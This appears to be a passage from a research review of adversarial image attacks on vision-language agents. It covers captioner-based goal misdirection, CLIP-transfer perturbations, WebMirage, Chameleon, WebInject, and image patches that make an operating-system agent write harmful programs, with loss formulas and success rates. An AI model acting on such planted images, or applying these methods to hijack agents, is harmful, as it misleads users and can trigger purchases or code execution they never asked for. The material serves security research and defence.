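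Across all tasks, the captioner attack succeeded in 67% of trials against an agent built on GPT-4V and in 31% against one built on GPT-4o. In the first version of the study, the two models differed most on goal misdirection, which succeeded in 57% of trials against GPT-4V and 11% against GPT-4o. It succeeded in 28% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 45% against Claude 3 Opus. Illusioning succeeded in 75% of trials against GPT-4V and 48% against GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted misdirection because OpenAI had begun to train models to rank instructions by their source. This would also explain why illusioning's false descriptions succeeded more often, since a statement about a jet ski's price contains no instruction to rank.

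Wu and colleagues then gave the altered images directly to GPT-4V and asked for a caption. It described the picture accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's text. The agent could therefore have read the picture correctly from its pixels, but it usually acted on the captioner's false description. They conclude that VLMs rely heavily on text when it conflicts with the image. In one recorded run, the agent reasoned its way to the right product when the image was clean, but under attack it followed the planted caption's instructions and clicked the wrong one without giving any reasons.

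The attack is therefore close to a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Unusually, the attacker writes nothing on the page, and the captioner turns the image's pixels into the message. The attack loses nearly all of its effect when a different model writes the captions. When each main model captioned the page's images itself, the captioner attack succeeded in only 5% or 6% of illusioning trials. This protection is expensive because every picture requires an extra call to a commercial model, and a page can have more than ten pictures.

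### The route through public CLIP encoders

For agents without an open captioner, Wu and colleagues applied the text-directed objective from the previous section to four public CLIP encoders at once. For the seller's planter, the false text might mention five planters and the true text might mention one.

The attack relies on feedback from commercial VLMs as well as on transfer. Wu and colleagues saved several candidate images during the optimisation, asked the VLMs to describe them and kept the one whose description was closest to the false text. An attacker would so need to query a VLM while preparing the image, which anyone with an ordinary account can do. The attack would probably do worse without this selection, though Wu and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

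Against GPT-4o, the CLIP attack succeeded in 19% of trials when the model captioned the images itself and in 10% when it had to read the picture from the screenshot without captions. These averages combine two kinds of goal, illusioning and misdirection, and the attack seems to have had very different success rates on them. The paper's first version reports the CLIP attack only for illusioning, with rates of 34% and 18% for the same two arrangements. All the pooled rates for GPT-4V and GPT-4o match the earlier separate ones if about 55% of the tasks were illusioning tasks and the CLIP attack never achieved a misdirection. For example, 55% of 34% is 18.7%. This is an inference from the published rates, but it makes sense because CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions of their content. A picture can therefore be moved towards "a white cellphone" much more readily than towards an order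 to upvote a post.

The first version also allows a comparison of all four models on the illusioning tasks. "Task success" in the table is how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack.

| Model | Outside captioner: task success | Captioner attack | Own captions: task success | CLIP attack | No captions: task success | CLIP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 75% | 77% | 43% | 60% | 21% |
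| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 56% | 64% | 32% | 44% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 58% | 62% | 26% | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 48% | 74% | 34% | 73% | 18% |

Wu and colleagues read these figures as a worrying trend in which changes that make an agent more capable also make it easier to attack. That fits three of the models, for which captions raised both task success and attack success. GPT-4o is an exception, because captions barely increased the number of tasks it completed but nearly doubled the success of the CLIP attack. A developer using GPT-4o on these tasks could have dropped the captions with little loss in task success.

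The figures for GPT-4V probably overstate the value of captions. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that the GPT-4V agent could solve with an outside captioner, which favors that setup over the same model without captions. The differences between models in the last column are also too small to support a ranking. If each rate is based on about 110 tasks, an 18% success rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

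Google describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as multimodal from the start, which suggests that it was not assembled from a separately trained CLIP encoder and a language model. The CLIP attack still fooled it in 32% of trials when it wrote its own captions. This shows that a model can be vulnerable without containing a public encoder, but not how the perturbation transfers to it.

With the full attack, GPT-4V's caption matched the attacker's text 71% of the time. The rate fell to 46% without the push away from the true description, and to between 9% and 31% with a single CLIP encoder in place of four, depending on the encoder. Wu and colleagues also found that perturbations worked better when prepared on a shrunken copy of the image than at full size. They attribute this to larger images offering more ways to exploit quirks of the four encoders that don't carry over to GPT-4V. Changing only the size at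 which GPT-4V received the image made little difference.

Wu and colleagues reran successful attacks from the same starting page with a different user request. The captioner attack succeeded again in 67% to 87% of cases and the CLIP attack in 56% to 70%, depending on the model. These rates are higher than the original ones partly because they cover only pictures that had already worked once. They show that a successful picture can still work when the request changes, which matters to a seller who cannot know what the next customer will ask for.

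### Picture size and neighbouring text

The CLIP attack succeeded against GPT-4V about twice as often when the model captioned each picture separately as when it read the whole screenshot. Pictures on a web page are small and usually have an accurate title or description of the product beside them. Wu and colleagues separated the effects of size and text in the synthetic test mentioned earlier. They placed four pictures on a blank background, with the first one altered, and asked the model to select the first picture that matched the attacker's description. They varied the size of the pictures and of the whole screenshot, and in half of the conditions they added text about the original picture.

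| Picture size / screenshot size (pixels) | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without text, the attack's success rate rises steadily with the share of the screenshot that the picture fills. Truthful text lowers the rate in every row, and by half or more in the first and third. With text, a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 22% for a 128-pixel picture in the small one, although it filled a smaller share of the frame. The number of pixels in the picture therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because a true description is less effective at counteracting a sharper false image.

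A model that chose at random among the four pictures would pick the altered one 25% of the time, so the rates are more useful for comparison with one another than as estimates of success on a real page. If pictures and screenshots are both square, the first two rows correspond to 0.4% and 1.6% of the screen's area and the last two to 6% and 25%. The 5% limit in the main experiments falls between these two pairs. A product photo in a crowded grid of search results is closer in size to the first two rows, while the large photo on a product's own page may be closer to the last two. Wu and colleagues expect mobile apps to be easier targets because they have less text and relatively larger images.

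The test also suggests why a captioner can help an attacker even when it has not been tampered with. The captioner receives each picture alone, at full size and without the seller's description, and the CLIP attack works best under these conditions. It then passes its mistake to the main model as text, which that model gives more weight than images.

### Tracing an attack through the agent

An overall success rate does not show which part of the agent failed. In the second version of the study, Wu and colleagues address this with a framework called Agent Robustness Evaluation, which treats the agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another if the first one's output is part of the second one's input. In an agent with a captioner, edges run from the web page to the captioner, from the captioner to the main model, and from the main model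 to the action. Another edge takes the screenshot directly from the page to the main model.

Each edge has a weight that measures how much adversarial influence passes along it. A comparison of the weights on either side of a component then indicates how far the component resists the attack. If the influence is 0.8 on the way in and falls to 0.4 on the way out, the component has passed on

$$\frac{0.4}{0.8}=0.5$$

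or half of what it received. A component with 0.4 on both sides would lead to the same final result without having resisted anything. The two cases call for different repairs. In the first the developer should look at whatever lies upstream and lets 0.8 through, and in the second the component itself offers no protection.

The proportions were the same when GPT-4o captioned its own images. The attack succeeded on 38% of the captions and 19% of the agent's actions, so half of the successful deceptions did not lead to the action the attacker wanted. In the captioner attack on GPT-4V, by contrast, the image itself barely misled the agent, which failed because of the caption it received.

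The influence a component passes on is harder to calculate when the component has several inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, the effect of a false caption depends on how clearly the screenshot contradicts it. A weight measured in one agent may therefore change when a developer adds or removes a component elsewhere in the graph.

### Evaluators and tree search

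Developers often add components that let an agent check its work or consider alternatives. Wu and colleagues tested two such designs. They started from the GPT-4o agent with a captioner, against which the attack succeeded in 31% of trials.

The first design is a reflexion agent. After each attempt, an evaluator model judges whether the agent has done what the user asked. If it finds a failure, the agent writes down what went wrong and tries again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when it compromised only the main model, but rose to 36% when it also compromised the evaluator.

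A clean evaluator lowers the rate because it can detect that the agent has bought the wrong planter and make the agent try again. An attacked evaluator that approved everything would leave the rate at 31%, because the agent would never make a second attempt. Apart from chance variation between runs, the rate can rise only if the attacked evaluator rejects some attempts that did not serve the attacker, and the agent then does what the attacker wants on a later attempt.

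The second design is tree search. The agent tries several possible actions, a value function (again a model) scores the page each one leads to, and the search continues from the most promising. The attack succeeded in 26% of trials with a clean value function and 38% with a compromised one. In this design, the attack depends less on the main model favouring the wrong product. It may be enough for the agent to explore that product, because a compromised value function can give its branch the highest score. A clean value function can discard a branch that the main model favoured.

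On 200 tasks, the fall from 31% to 25% is a difference of 12 tasks, and the rise from 31% to 36% is a difference of 10. Each rate has a standard error of a little over 3 percentage points, so either change could partly be luck. The difference between clean and compromised components is less likely to be luck. It is 11 points for the evaluator and 12 for the value function, each more than twice its standard error if the runs are treated as independent samples.

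These results qualify the earlier claim that better performance brings greater vulnerability. Extra computation helped the attacker only when the added component was within the attacker's reach, and otherwise it helped the user. An evaluator that receives the same screenshot and captions as the main model is likely to repeat the main model's errors, but one that uses other evidence, such as the product's record in the shop's database, might not. Even an evaluator the attacker hasn't compromised judges an attempt only after the agent has acted, so it can have a planter removed from the cart but may be too late if the agent has already paid or posted a comment.

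### The models tested and later results

The commercial models that Wu and colleagues tested are old: a preview version of GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, a preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro from April 2024 and the first release of GPT-4o, from May 2024. The rates they measured cannot be carried over to current agents, which use later models and often read pages differently. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as well-engineered versions of existing methods and their results as a lower bound on the risk.

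Researchers have since reused parts of VWA-Adv, but their tests differ from the original, so the results are hard to compare directly. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) reran the tasks in which the attacker plants text on the page and omitted the image attacks. The original handwritten messages still worked on some newer models. On the two halves of the task set, they succeeded in 47% and 51% of trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 49% and 50% with Gemini 2 Flash. With GPT-4o, the rates were 36% and 44%.

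Wang and colleagues then used a program to rewrite the messages repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best on GPT-4o. On tasks not used in this search, the success rate rose from 44% to 59% on GPT-4o but fell from 51% to 42% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models were therefore still vulnerable to planted text, though no single style of message worked best on all of them. These results are relevant to the captioner attack, which also ends in planted text, but they don't show whether the altered images would still make an up-to-date captioner produce such text.

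Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. They object that Wu and colleagues optimised their images without any surrounding page and then placed them into one. In their example, the same picture appeared in different positions among different products in two consecutive searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. When Zhang and colleagues varied position and surroundings in simulated versions of six websites, earlier image attacks, including Wu and colleagues', had success rates near zero.

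The objection is much stronger for an agent that reads the whole screenshot than for one that relies on a captioner. A captioner receives the picture by itself, so surrounding items cannot alter the caption, and moving the picture matters only if the site also resizes it. For screenshot agents, Wu and colleagues' own synthetic test had already shown the attack succeeding less often with smaller pictures and truthful text. Zhang and colleagues tested screenshot agents built on open models such as Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. The attacker wanted these agents to take a specific action, which is harder to achieve than making them believe something false about a product's colour.

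Han and colleagues adapted the attack to agents running on open models and measured success rates between 8.9% and 15.6%, counting an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended click. *WAInjectBench* (2025) uses VWA-Adv's images and screenshots to test programs that detect injected content. None of these four studies repeats the original image attacks on newer commercial models, so the 10% to 67% success rates that Wu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o and GPT-4V describe only models from 2024 or earlier.

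## Attacks on the click that the browser executes

Han and colleagues built an attack called WebMirage to close the gap between a model's answer and the browser's action. They design the attacker's picture with the browser's click in mind, and they count a success only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. By this measure, earlier attacks did poorly and WebMirage did very well, but WebMirage needs far more access to the agent than an ordinary seller is likely to have.

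### Between the answer and the click

Suppose a shop lists four guitars that fit a user's request and shuffles them on each visit, while the element numbers stay with the positions. One seller has altered her product photo so that the model always writes "click [21]", the number her guitar had when she prepared the photo. Her attack's success rate is 100% if measured by the model's answer but 25% if measured by which guitar the browser clicks, no better than a random choice among the four.

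The attack is also harder because the other guitars fit the request too. The altered photo has to make the agent choose its guitar over the others, and a photo that works against one set of guitars may fail against another.

The agent's code also discards most of the model's answer. SeeAct, one of the agents that Han and colleagues tested, keeps only an element's letter, an action and a value. An attack can therefore change all of the model's reasoning without changing the click, and an attacker who tries to dictate the whole answer puts most of the effort into text that the code discards.

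### How WebMirage sets its target

Han and colleagues first find positions on the page that could hold the attacker's picture. They treat two positions as interchangeable if their elements have the same function, such as listing a product, and nearly the same size. During the optimisation, they repeatedly rebuild the page with the attacker's picture in a randomly chosen position and other pictures of the same kind in the rest. Everything outside these positions stays the same.

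For each version of the page, they also rebuild the agent's list of candidates and look up the current label of the attacker's item. The target answer contains that label, so the same picture may have "click [21]" as its target in one version and "click [34]" in the next. Because a fixed pattern of pixels can't encode a changing label, the optimisation presumably has to find pixels that make the model choose the item, and the model then takes the label from the page.

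The last step is to work out which words of the answer matter. Han and colleagues trace the model's answer through the agent's source code, from the variable that receives it to the function that sends a command to the browser. They keep only the tokens that affect the command. Write k for the position of the attacker's picture, z for the other pictures, I for the resulting screenshot and q for the text input, which includes the user's request and the candidate list. If y is the target answer with the right label and A is the set of token positions that determine the command, the attacker seeks

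$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\Big[-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\log P\big(y_k^{\,j}\mid y_k^{<j},\,I_{k,z}(\delta),\,q_k\big)\Big]$$

Restricting the target to A shortened it from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average across four agent configurations. The loss is averaged over tokens, so a one-token label accounts for 1/88 of it in the long version and more than a tenth in the short one. The loss is still computed as if the model had already written the earlier words of the target answer, but in operation the model writes its own. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee the click, which is a good reason to measure what the browser does.

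### What WebMirage achieved

Han and colleagues' tests cover 2,250 tasks. They ran 1,710 of these on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, using two research agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each with five open VLMs. They ran the other 540 in VisualWebArena's shop, with a sixth VLM, CogVLM, and two ways of listing the candidates. The table gives the share of attacked decisions in which the browser clicked the attacker's item. VWA-Adv, named after its test set, is an attack by Wu and colleagues, and Chameleon is one by Zhang and colleagues. Han and colleagues adapted both to the new goal.

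| Agent configuration | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage, loss on whole answer | WebMirage, loss on command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 14.5% | 16.7% | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 15.6% | 17.9% | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 8.9% | 18.4% | 70.8% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 9.3% | 16.6% | 72.6% | 95.8% |
| Mean | 12.1% | 17.4% | 70.4% | 91.9% |

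Restricting the loss to the command, instead of the whole answer, raised the mean by about 21 points. The true difference may be smaller, because every run on the whole answer reached the optimisation time limit before converging. Even with the loss on the whole answer, WebMirage far outperformed the two older attacks, so most of its lead must come from something other than the shorter target. The obvious candidates are the varied pages and correct labels.

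When the item with the altered picture was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of decisions. This fits the idea that the altered pixels influence the choice among suitable items rather than force a click regardless of context. That would also make the attack harder to notice, since a user who asks for a guitar still gets one, though not the one the agent would otherwise have chosen.

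Han and colleagues ran SeeAct from the user's request to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider to see what happens after the click. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 86.9% of runs, 3.1 points below the rate for the single click. The 265 runs that make up this difference usually failed because of login requirements, pop-ups or pages that didn't load. SeeAct rarely corrected its mistake after picking the attacker's item, and drifted away from it by itself in only 25 of these runs.

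Han and colleagues measured the 91.9% on page arrangements they had used to prepare the pictures, but with new user requests. With SeeAct, new arrangements lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.8 points in three of the four kinds of service and by 5.2 to 8.1 points in home services. Weighted by number of tasks, the average fell from 90% to about 86%. In a harder test of 420 shopping tasks with exactly four suitable products, the rate fell to 80% when the rivals changed and the attacker's position shifted the most. Rewording the requests had little effect, lowering the average over a selection of sites and agents from 94.1% to 89.8%.

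Picture size mattered more. On test pages with four equally large pictures, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials when the attacker's picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Han and colleagues prepared a separate perturbation for each size, so these differences don't come from reusing one perturbation at different sizes. Small thumbnails may also explain why home services had the lowest success rates. Another possible reason is that people choose a babysitter by experience and other attributes that a photo doesn't show. Success also rose with the limit on pixel changes. For shopping tasks, the average rate was 73.2% at 8/255 and 93.8% at 16/255, the study's usual limit.

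### A strong attacker and a selected set of tasks

These rates assume that the attacker has the agent's code and its model's weights. Han and colleagues present WebMirage as a worst-case test and say that this setting represents open-source deployments. The six VLMs have 4 to 34 billion parameters. Most date from 2023 or 2024, and none is a closed commercial model. The perturbations transferred well only to models closely related to the one they were made for.

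The choice of tasks also raises the attack success rates. Han and colleagues kept a task only if, without an attack, the agent completed it and chose something other than the attacker's item. Every success is therefore a changed decision, and no baseline has to be subtracted. But the filter also removes the tasks that these rather weak agents would have failed anyway, and they don't report how many there were. An attacker who uploaded such a picture would also encounter agents that never reach the product page.

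In the public-site tests, a controlled browser loaded the real page and replaced one picture locally, so nothing was uploaded to the site. This avoided affecting real customers and merchants, but it also skipped any resizing or compression the site applies to new pictures. Han and colleagues tested JPEG compression separately and found that it weakened the attack without stopping it.

WebMirage also applies only to agents that choose from a list of labelled elements. Han and colleagues left out agents that instead give the screen coordinates of a click. For those agents, the target would be a pair of coordinates that changes whenever the layout does. The same method might work on them, but nobody has shown this with WebMirage.

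### How fair the comparison is

The low scores for VWA-Adv are consistent with the rates of up to 67% that Wu and colleagues measured, because Han and colleagues used different models and required a click on one particular item. SeeAct and WebVoyager have no separate captioner, so the adapted attack targeted the model's reasoning. It altered the picture to make the reasoning name the attacker's item as the best match, and relied on the agent to then click that item. The agent did so in about 15% of cases. Han and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning changed, so it isn't clear whether the attack usually failed to change the reasoning or changed it without affecting the click.

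Chameleon had a different handicap. Zhang and colleagues designed it to make the agent open a certain web address, which means the same thing on every page. Han and colleagues changed the goal to a click on the label that the attacker's item had on one reference page, and kept that label fixed while the surroundings changed. This exposed Chameleon to the problem of moving labels, which its original target avoids. They also limited pixel changes to 16/255, half the original limit. The 17.4% is fair evidence that a fixed label is a poor target, but it doesn't measure how well Chameleon achieves its original goal.

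### Chameleon on changing pages

Zhang and colleagues turned six shopping, video, music and social media sites into page templates, using a language model to remove the content from each real page and keep the layout. They then filled the templates from an average of more than 5,000 items per site, varied the position of the attacker's picture and had another model write suitable requests.

They also added a term to the loss that draws the model's attention to the picture. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. If Ā_in is the average weight on the tiles that overlap the attacker's picture and Ā_out is the average on the rest of the screenshot, the extra term is

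$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{out}}}{\bar A_{\text{in}}}$$

The term decreases as the model's attention moves from the rest of the page to the picture. Zhang and colleagues added it because the model's attention had spread over other parts of the page in their failed attacks.

On 1,200 new screenshots per site, Chameleon's average success rate was 16.6% against Qwen2-VL-7B, 26.2% against UI-TARS-7B, 32.6% against OS-Atlas-7B and 50.1% against LLaVA-1.5-13B. An attack that ignored the surroundings averaged between 3.9% and 6.4%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated pages with 100 screenshots collected by hand, the rate fell by about 16 points on each of the two models they tried. Removing the attention term lowered it by only 4.6 and 7.5 points. The variety of pages therefore contributed more than the attention term, which is consistent with WebMirage's results.

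Zhang and colleagues count a success only if the model's command matches the target exactly. An added "www" is a failure even if the browser would open the same site, so their success rates are too low in this respect. The main tests check only the model's answer, and no browser carries it out. In one case, Zhang and colleagues let the agent control a browser on a sealed-off copy of a music site. The agent opened the playlist the user had asked for when shown the original picture, but went straight to the attacker's page when shown the altered one. This single run shows that the full sequence can happen, but is little evidence of how often it would.

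### Control over the whole page

*WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who owns the website or has broken into it, knows the weights of the agent's model and can change every visible pixel slightly. The target is usually a click at a randomly chosen point on the screen. Fixed coordinates work here because the attacker decides what the page looks like, but they would be a poor target for a seller whose listing moves.

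The remaining difficulty is that a computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor, so the pixels in the screenshot differ from those that the browser produced. The adjustment provides no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate it and passed the gradients through that network. They found this step essential, since perturbations computed directly on the screenshot and then added to the page's pixels never succeeded.

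WebInject's average success rate was between 96.3% and 97.5% for five open models, on more than 700 saved or synthetic pages. Success again means the model's answer matched the target exactly. The pages were known in advance, so these results don't show how well the attack works when the surroundings change. A site's owner may also not need such an attack, since the owner can already change where every link leads. The clearest use is probably click fraud, where the owner wants an agent to click an advertisement that looks normal to people.

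### Images that produce a whole program

An operating-system agent controls a whole computer, not only a browser, so a successful attack can do more harm. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents in a Windows test environment. The agent's model receives a screenshot with numbered boxes and a long text description, and it outputs code that the agent runs. The attack uses Malicious Image Patches, which, despite their name, are small perturbations confined to one region of the screen rather than patches with unrestricted content. The region was part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post and filled about a seventh of the screen.

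Aichberger and colleagues used an image to make the agent write a complete program of 33 or 52 tokens, word for word. One program exhausts the computer's memory and the other opens a pornographic website. They chose this over steering the agent towards a harmful goal because they found that a steered agent might be unable to write the program itself. The agent runs the code it writes, so its answer leads almost directly to the harmful action.

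An image prepared for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on another screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then prepared images using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. On new requests and new screenshots, these images succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampling should lower the success rate somewhat, because every token has to be right. If each token in a 52-token program had a 99% chance of being right, the whole program would be right only 59% of the time, so the images must have raised the probability of most tokens well above 99%.

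The new screenshots were less varied than Zhang and colleagues' pages. Desktop icons moved but never covered the image, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. When Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the attack and let the image move around the page, its average success rate was between 5.8% and 11.1%. They used other models and a different target, so the two studies don't conflict directly, but the gap suggests that the attack succeeds largely because the image stays in a stable position.

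Aichberger and colleagues also tested whether the attack works in the middle of a task. The agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it saw the image, so its input by then included a record of its earlier steps. On new screenshots, the images succeeded in 42% or 67% of trials, depending on the program, when the model always chose the most likely token.

All four attacks require access to the weights of the agent's model. They differ mainly in which pixels the attacker controls and what counts as success.

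| Attack | Pixels under the attacker's control | Criterion for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMirage (Han and colleagues) | One picture | Browser clicks the attacker's item | 85% to 96% on known page arrangements |
| Chameleon (Zhang and colleagues) | One picture | Answer matches a command to open an address | 17% to 50% on new simulated pages |
| WebInject (Wang and colleagues) | The whole visible page | Answer matches a click at fixed coordinates | 96% to 98% on known pages |
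| Malicious Image Patches (Aichberger and colleagues) | About a seventh of the screen | Answer matches a whole program | 75% to 90% on new screens, with random sampling |

### What gradients through the whole model add

With gradients through the whole model, the attacker can calculate which change in the embedding leads to the desired action instead of guessing it. Let h = E(x) be the encoder's output for the screenshot x, q the text input and y the command that the attacker wants. By the chain rule,

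$$\nabla_x\log P(y\mid h,q)=J_E(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_h\log P(y\mid h,q)$$

Here J_E describes how each pixel affects the encoder's output, and an attack on the encoder also uses this factor. The other factor is the direction the encoder's output should move to make the command more likely. An encoder attack has to substitute another direction, such as the one from "one planter" to "five planters".

The calculated direction reflects everything after the encoder. If the projector discards some change in the embedding, the gradient is zero along that change. The direction also depends on q, and therefore on the user's request, the rival items and the labels. Averaging the gradient over many pages favours pixel changes that make the right label more likely wherever the picture appears.

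Access to these gradients alone isn't enough. When Han and colleagues adapted VWA-Adv to SeeAct, they optimised it against text written by the full model. The adapted attack reached 14.5%, compared with 90.0% for WebMirage on the same tasks. The two attacks aimed at different words, and only WebMirage varied the page. None of the four studies tests a pure encoder attack on the same tasks, so the size of the advantage over that method is unmeasured.

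The calculation also takes much more computing time, as Zini and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-VL, and the resulting image may work only on the weights used to compute it. Aichberger and colleagues prepared an image on three Llama models together, including the 90-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. The image worked on all three but failed on the 90-billion-parameter version without that training. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses may therefore gain little from such precise gradients, and an attacker facing a closed model cannot compute them.

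## Using public CLIP encoders to attack closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main models, so attackers usually prepare their images on public CLIP encoders and rely on the attack transferring to the closed model. These images often make a closed model describe a picture wrongly, and they still worked on commercial models in August 2026. There is much less evidence that they change what an agent chooses or does.

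### Why several surrogates work better than one

A perturbation prepared on one encoder partly exploits quirks that no other model has. Averaging over several encoders reduces the influence of these quirks, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the best direction for changing the pixels is a sum of two parts for every model, the victim included. One part has length s and is the same for all models. The other has length r, differs from model to model, and is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other models' quirks. The average direction over M surrogates then has a cosine with the victim's best direction of

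$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+r^2/M}\,\sqrt{s^2+r^2}}$$

If r is three times s, the cosine is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.18 with four and 0.26 with 19, and it stays below 0.32 however many are added. Even 0.10 is far above the cosine of about 0.003 that is typical for a random direction in an image of 150,528 values. In practice, surrogates share some quirks, so adding more of the same kind helps less. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a pool of 19 encoders, including SigLIP models, that differ in architecture, training data and input size, and draw 12 at random for each step.

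Jia and colleagues compare how well their method, FOA-Attack, and two earlier ones work on closed models. FOA-Attack uses three public CLIP encoders to alter a picture so that a closed model will describe it as it would a chosen target image. The two smaller encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, cut the image into tiles 16 and 32 pixels wide. The third is a larger model trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. In the test, the closed model describes both the altered picture and the target, and a judge model rates how similar the descriptions are. The attack counts as a success if the score exceeds 0.5, which roughly means that both descriptions have the same subject. The table gives each method's success rate on 1,000 images.

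| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | ViT-B/16 | 16.2% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| AttackVLM | ViT-B/32 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| AttackVLM | LAION model | 39.7% | 28.9% | 0.3% |
| M-Attack | All three | 60.3% | 44.8% | 6.0% |
| FOA-Attack | All three | 75.1% | 53.4% | 11.9% |

An ensemble alone isn't enough, since SSA-CWA, an older ensemble attack, stayed below 1% on all three models. M-Attack differs from its predecessors mainly by randomly cropping and resizing the image during optimisation. This probably forces the pattern to work at many positions and scales, so it depends less on how one encoder divides the image into tiles.

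FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogates on which progress is slow. In a test on 100 images, this raised success on GPT-4o from 79% to 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* presents a successor that instead gives more weight to surrogates on which similarity is rising fastest. It also reports a gain over equal weights, so the best way to combine surrogates remains unclear.

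Resolution matters because the attacker doesn't know how a closed model resizes its input. If the model shrinks a photo to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel is roughly the average of 16 original ones, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel nearly disappears. The random crops in Jiang and colleagues' method help the attack survive resizing and let a seller keep a photo at its normal resolution.

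The choice of target also affects transfer. Jiang and colleagues tried to make models mistake one familiar thing for another, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, half the limit in most other studies. They counted a success if the model's description matched the false concept or no longer matched the true one. The attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 95% of trials with cats and dogs but in only 45% with bicycles and motorcycles. Averaged over six such pairs, the success rate was 70.0% on Qwen-2.5-VL, 65.8% on GPT-4o, 62.5% on GPT-4.1 and 30.0% on Mistral's open model Pixtral-Large.

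Even a successful attack may convey little detail. Jia and colleagues checked GPT-4o's descriptions for three keywords per target image. At least one appeared in 92% of the descriptions, but all three appeared in only 27%. Getting the model to report "a dog" is therefore much easier than getting it to report a particular dog in a particular place.

### Tests on commercial models in 2026

The successor study reran the older attacks on newer models. It used 1,000 image pairs and added DINOv2 and a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B, as surrogates alongside the three CLIP encoders. FOA-Attack succeeded on 35.0% of pairs against GPT-5.5, 34.0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 58.1% against Claude Opus 4.8.

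Compared with 2025, the attack did worse on OpenAI's models and much better on Anthropic's. The results aren't directly comparable, because the surrogates had changed and the models now had to answer in 25 words or fewer. Even so, they show that the low attack success rates on Claude 3.5 don't necessarily carry over to later Claude models.

The new attack, IAU-FOA, also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the optimisation. It raised the three rates to 69.6%, 77.6% and 82.2%. A further test in August 2026 covered five newer models:

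| Model | MPCAttack (strongest older attack on average) | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Without the changes in brightness and colour, the average success rate on six earlier commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Both figures come from only 100 image pairs, which were also used to choose the attack's settings. On all 1,000 pairs, the full attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, so the smaller test probably overstates the attack's success rate.

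Longer reasoning doesn't seem to protect a model either. Jia and colleagues found the same 81% attack success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as on GPT-4o, again with 100 images. If the encoder already represents a cat as a dog, the model's reasoning starts from that error.

In all of these tests, a model describes one picture that fills its whole view. None includes a web page, rival products or a task to carry out.

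### Steering an agent's choice

Jiang and colleagues tested whether altered pictures also change what an agent selects. Their agent receives a page of eight items that all fit the user's request, such as romantic films or Bluetooth speakers, and must pick one. The attacker can change only the thumbnail and text of one randomly chosen item. An agent with no preference would pick that item 12.5% of the time.

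The text attack uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the item's description in small steps, with the victim agent's choice after each step guiding the next edit. The combined attack, Cross-Modal Preference Steering, also has GPT-4.1 propose a concept that supports the new wording, and alters the thumbnail to move its embedding towards that concept. The attacker needs to query the agent repeatedly but doesn't need access to its weights. The table shows how often the agent picked the attacker's item in 100 rounds per setting.

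| Model | Films: text only | Films: text and image | Shop: text only | Shop: text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral-Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

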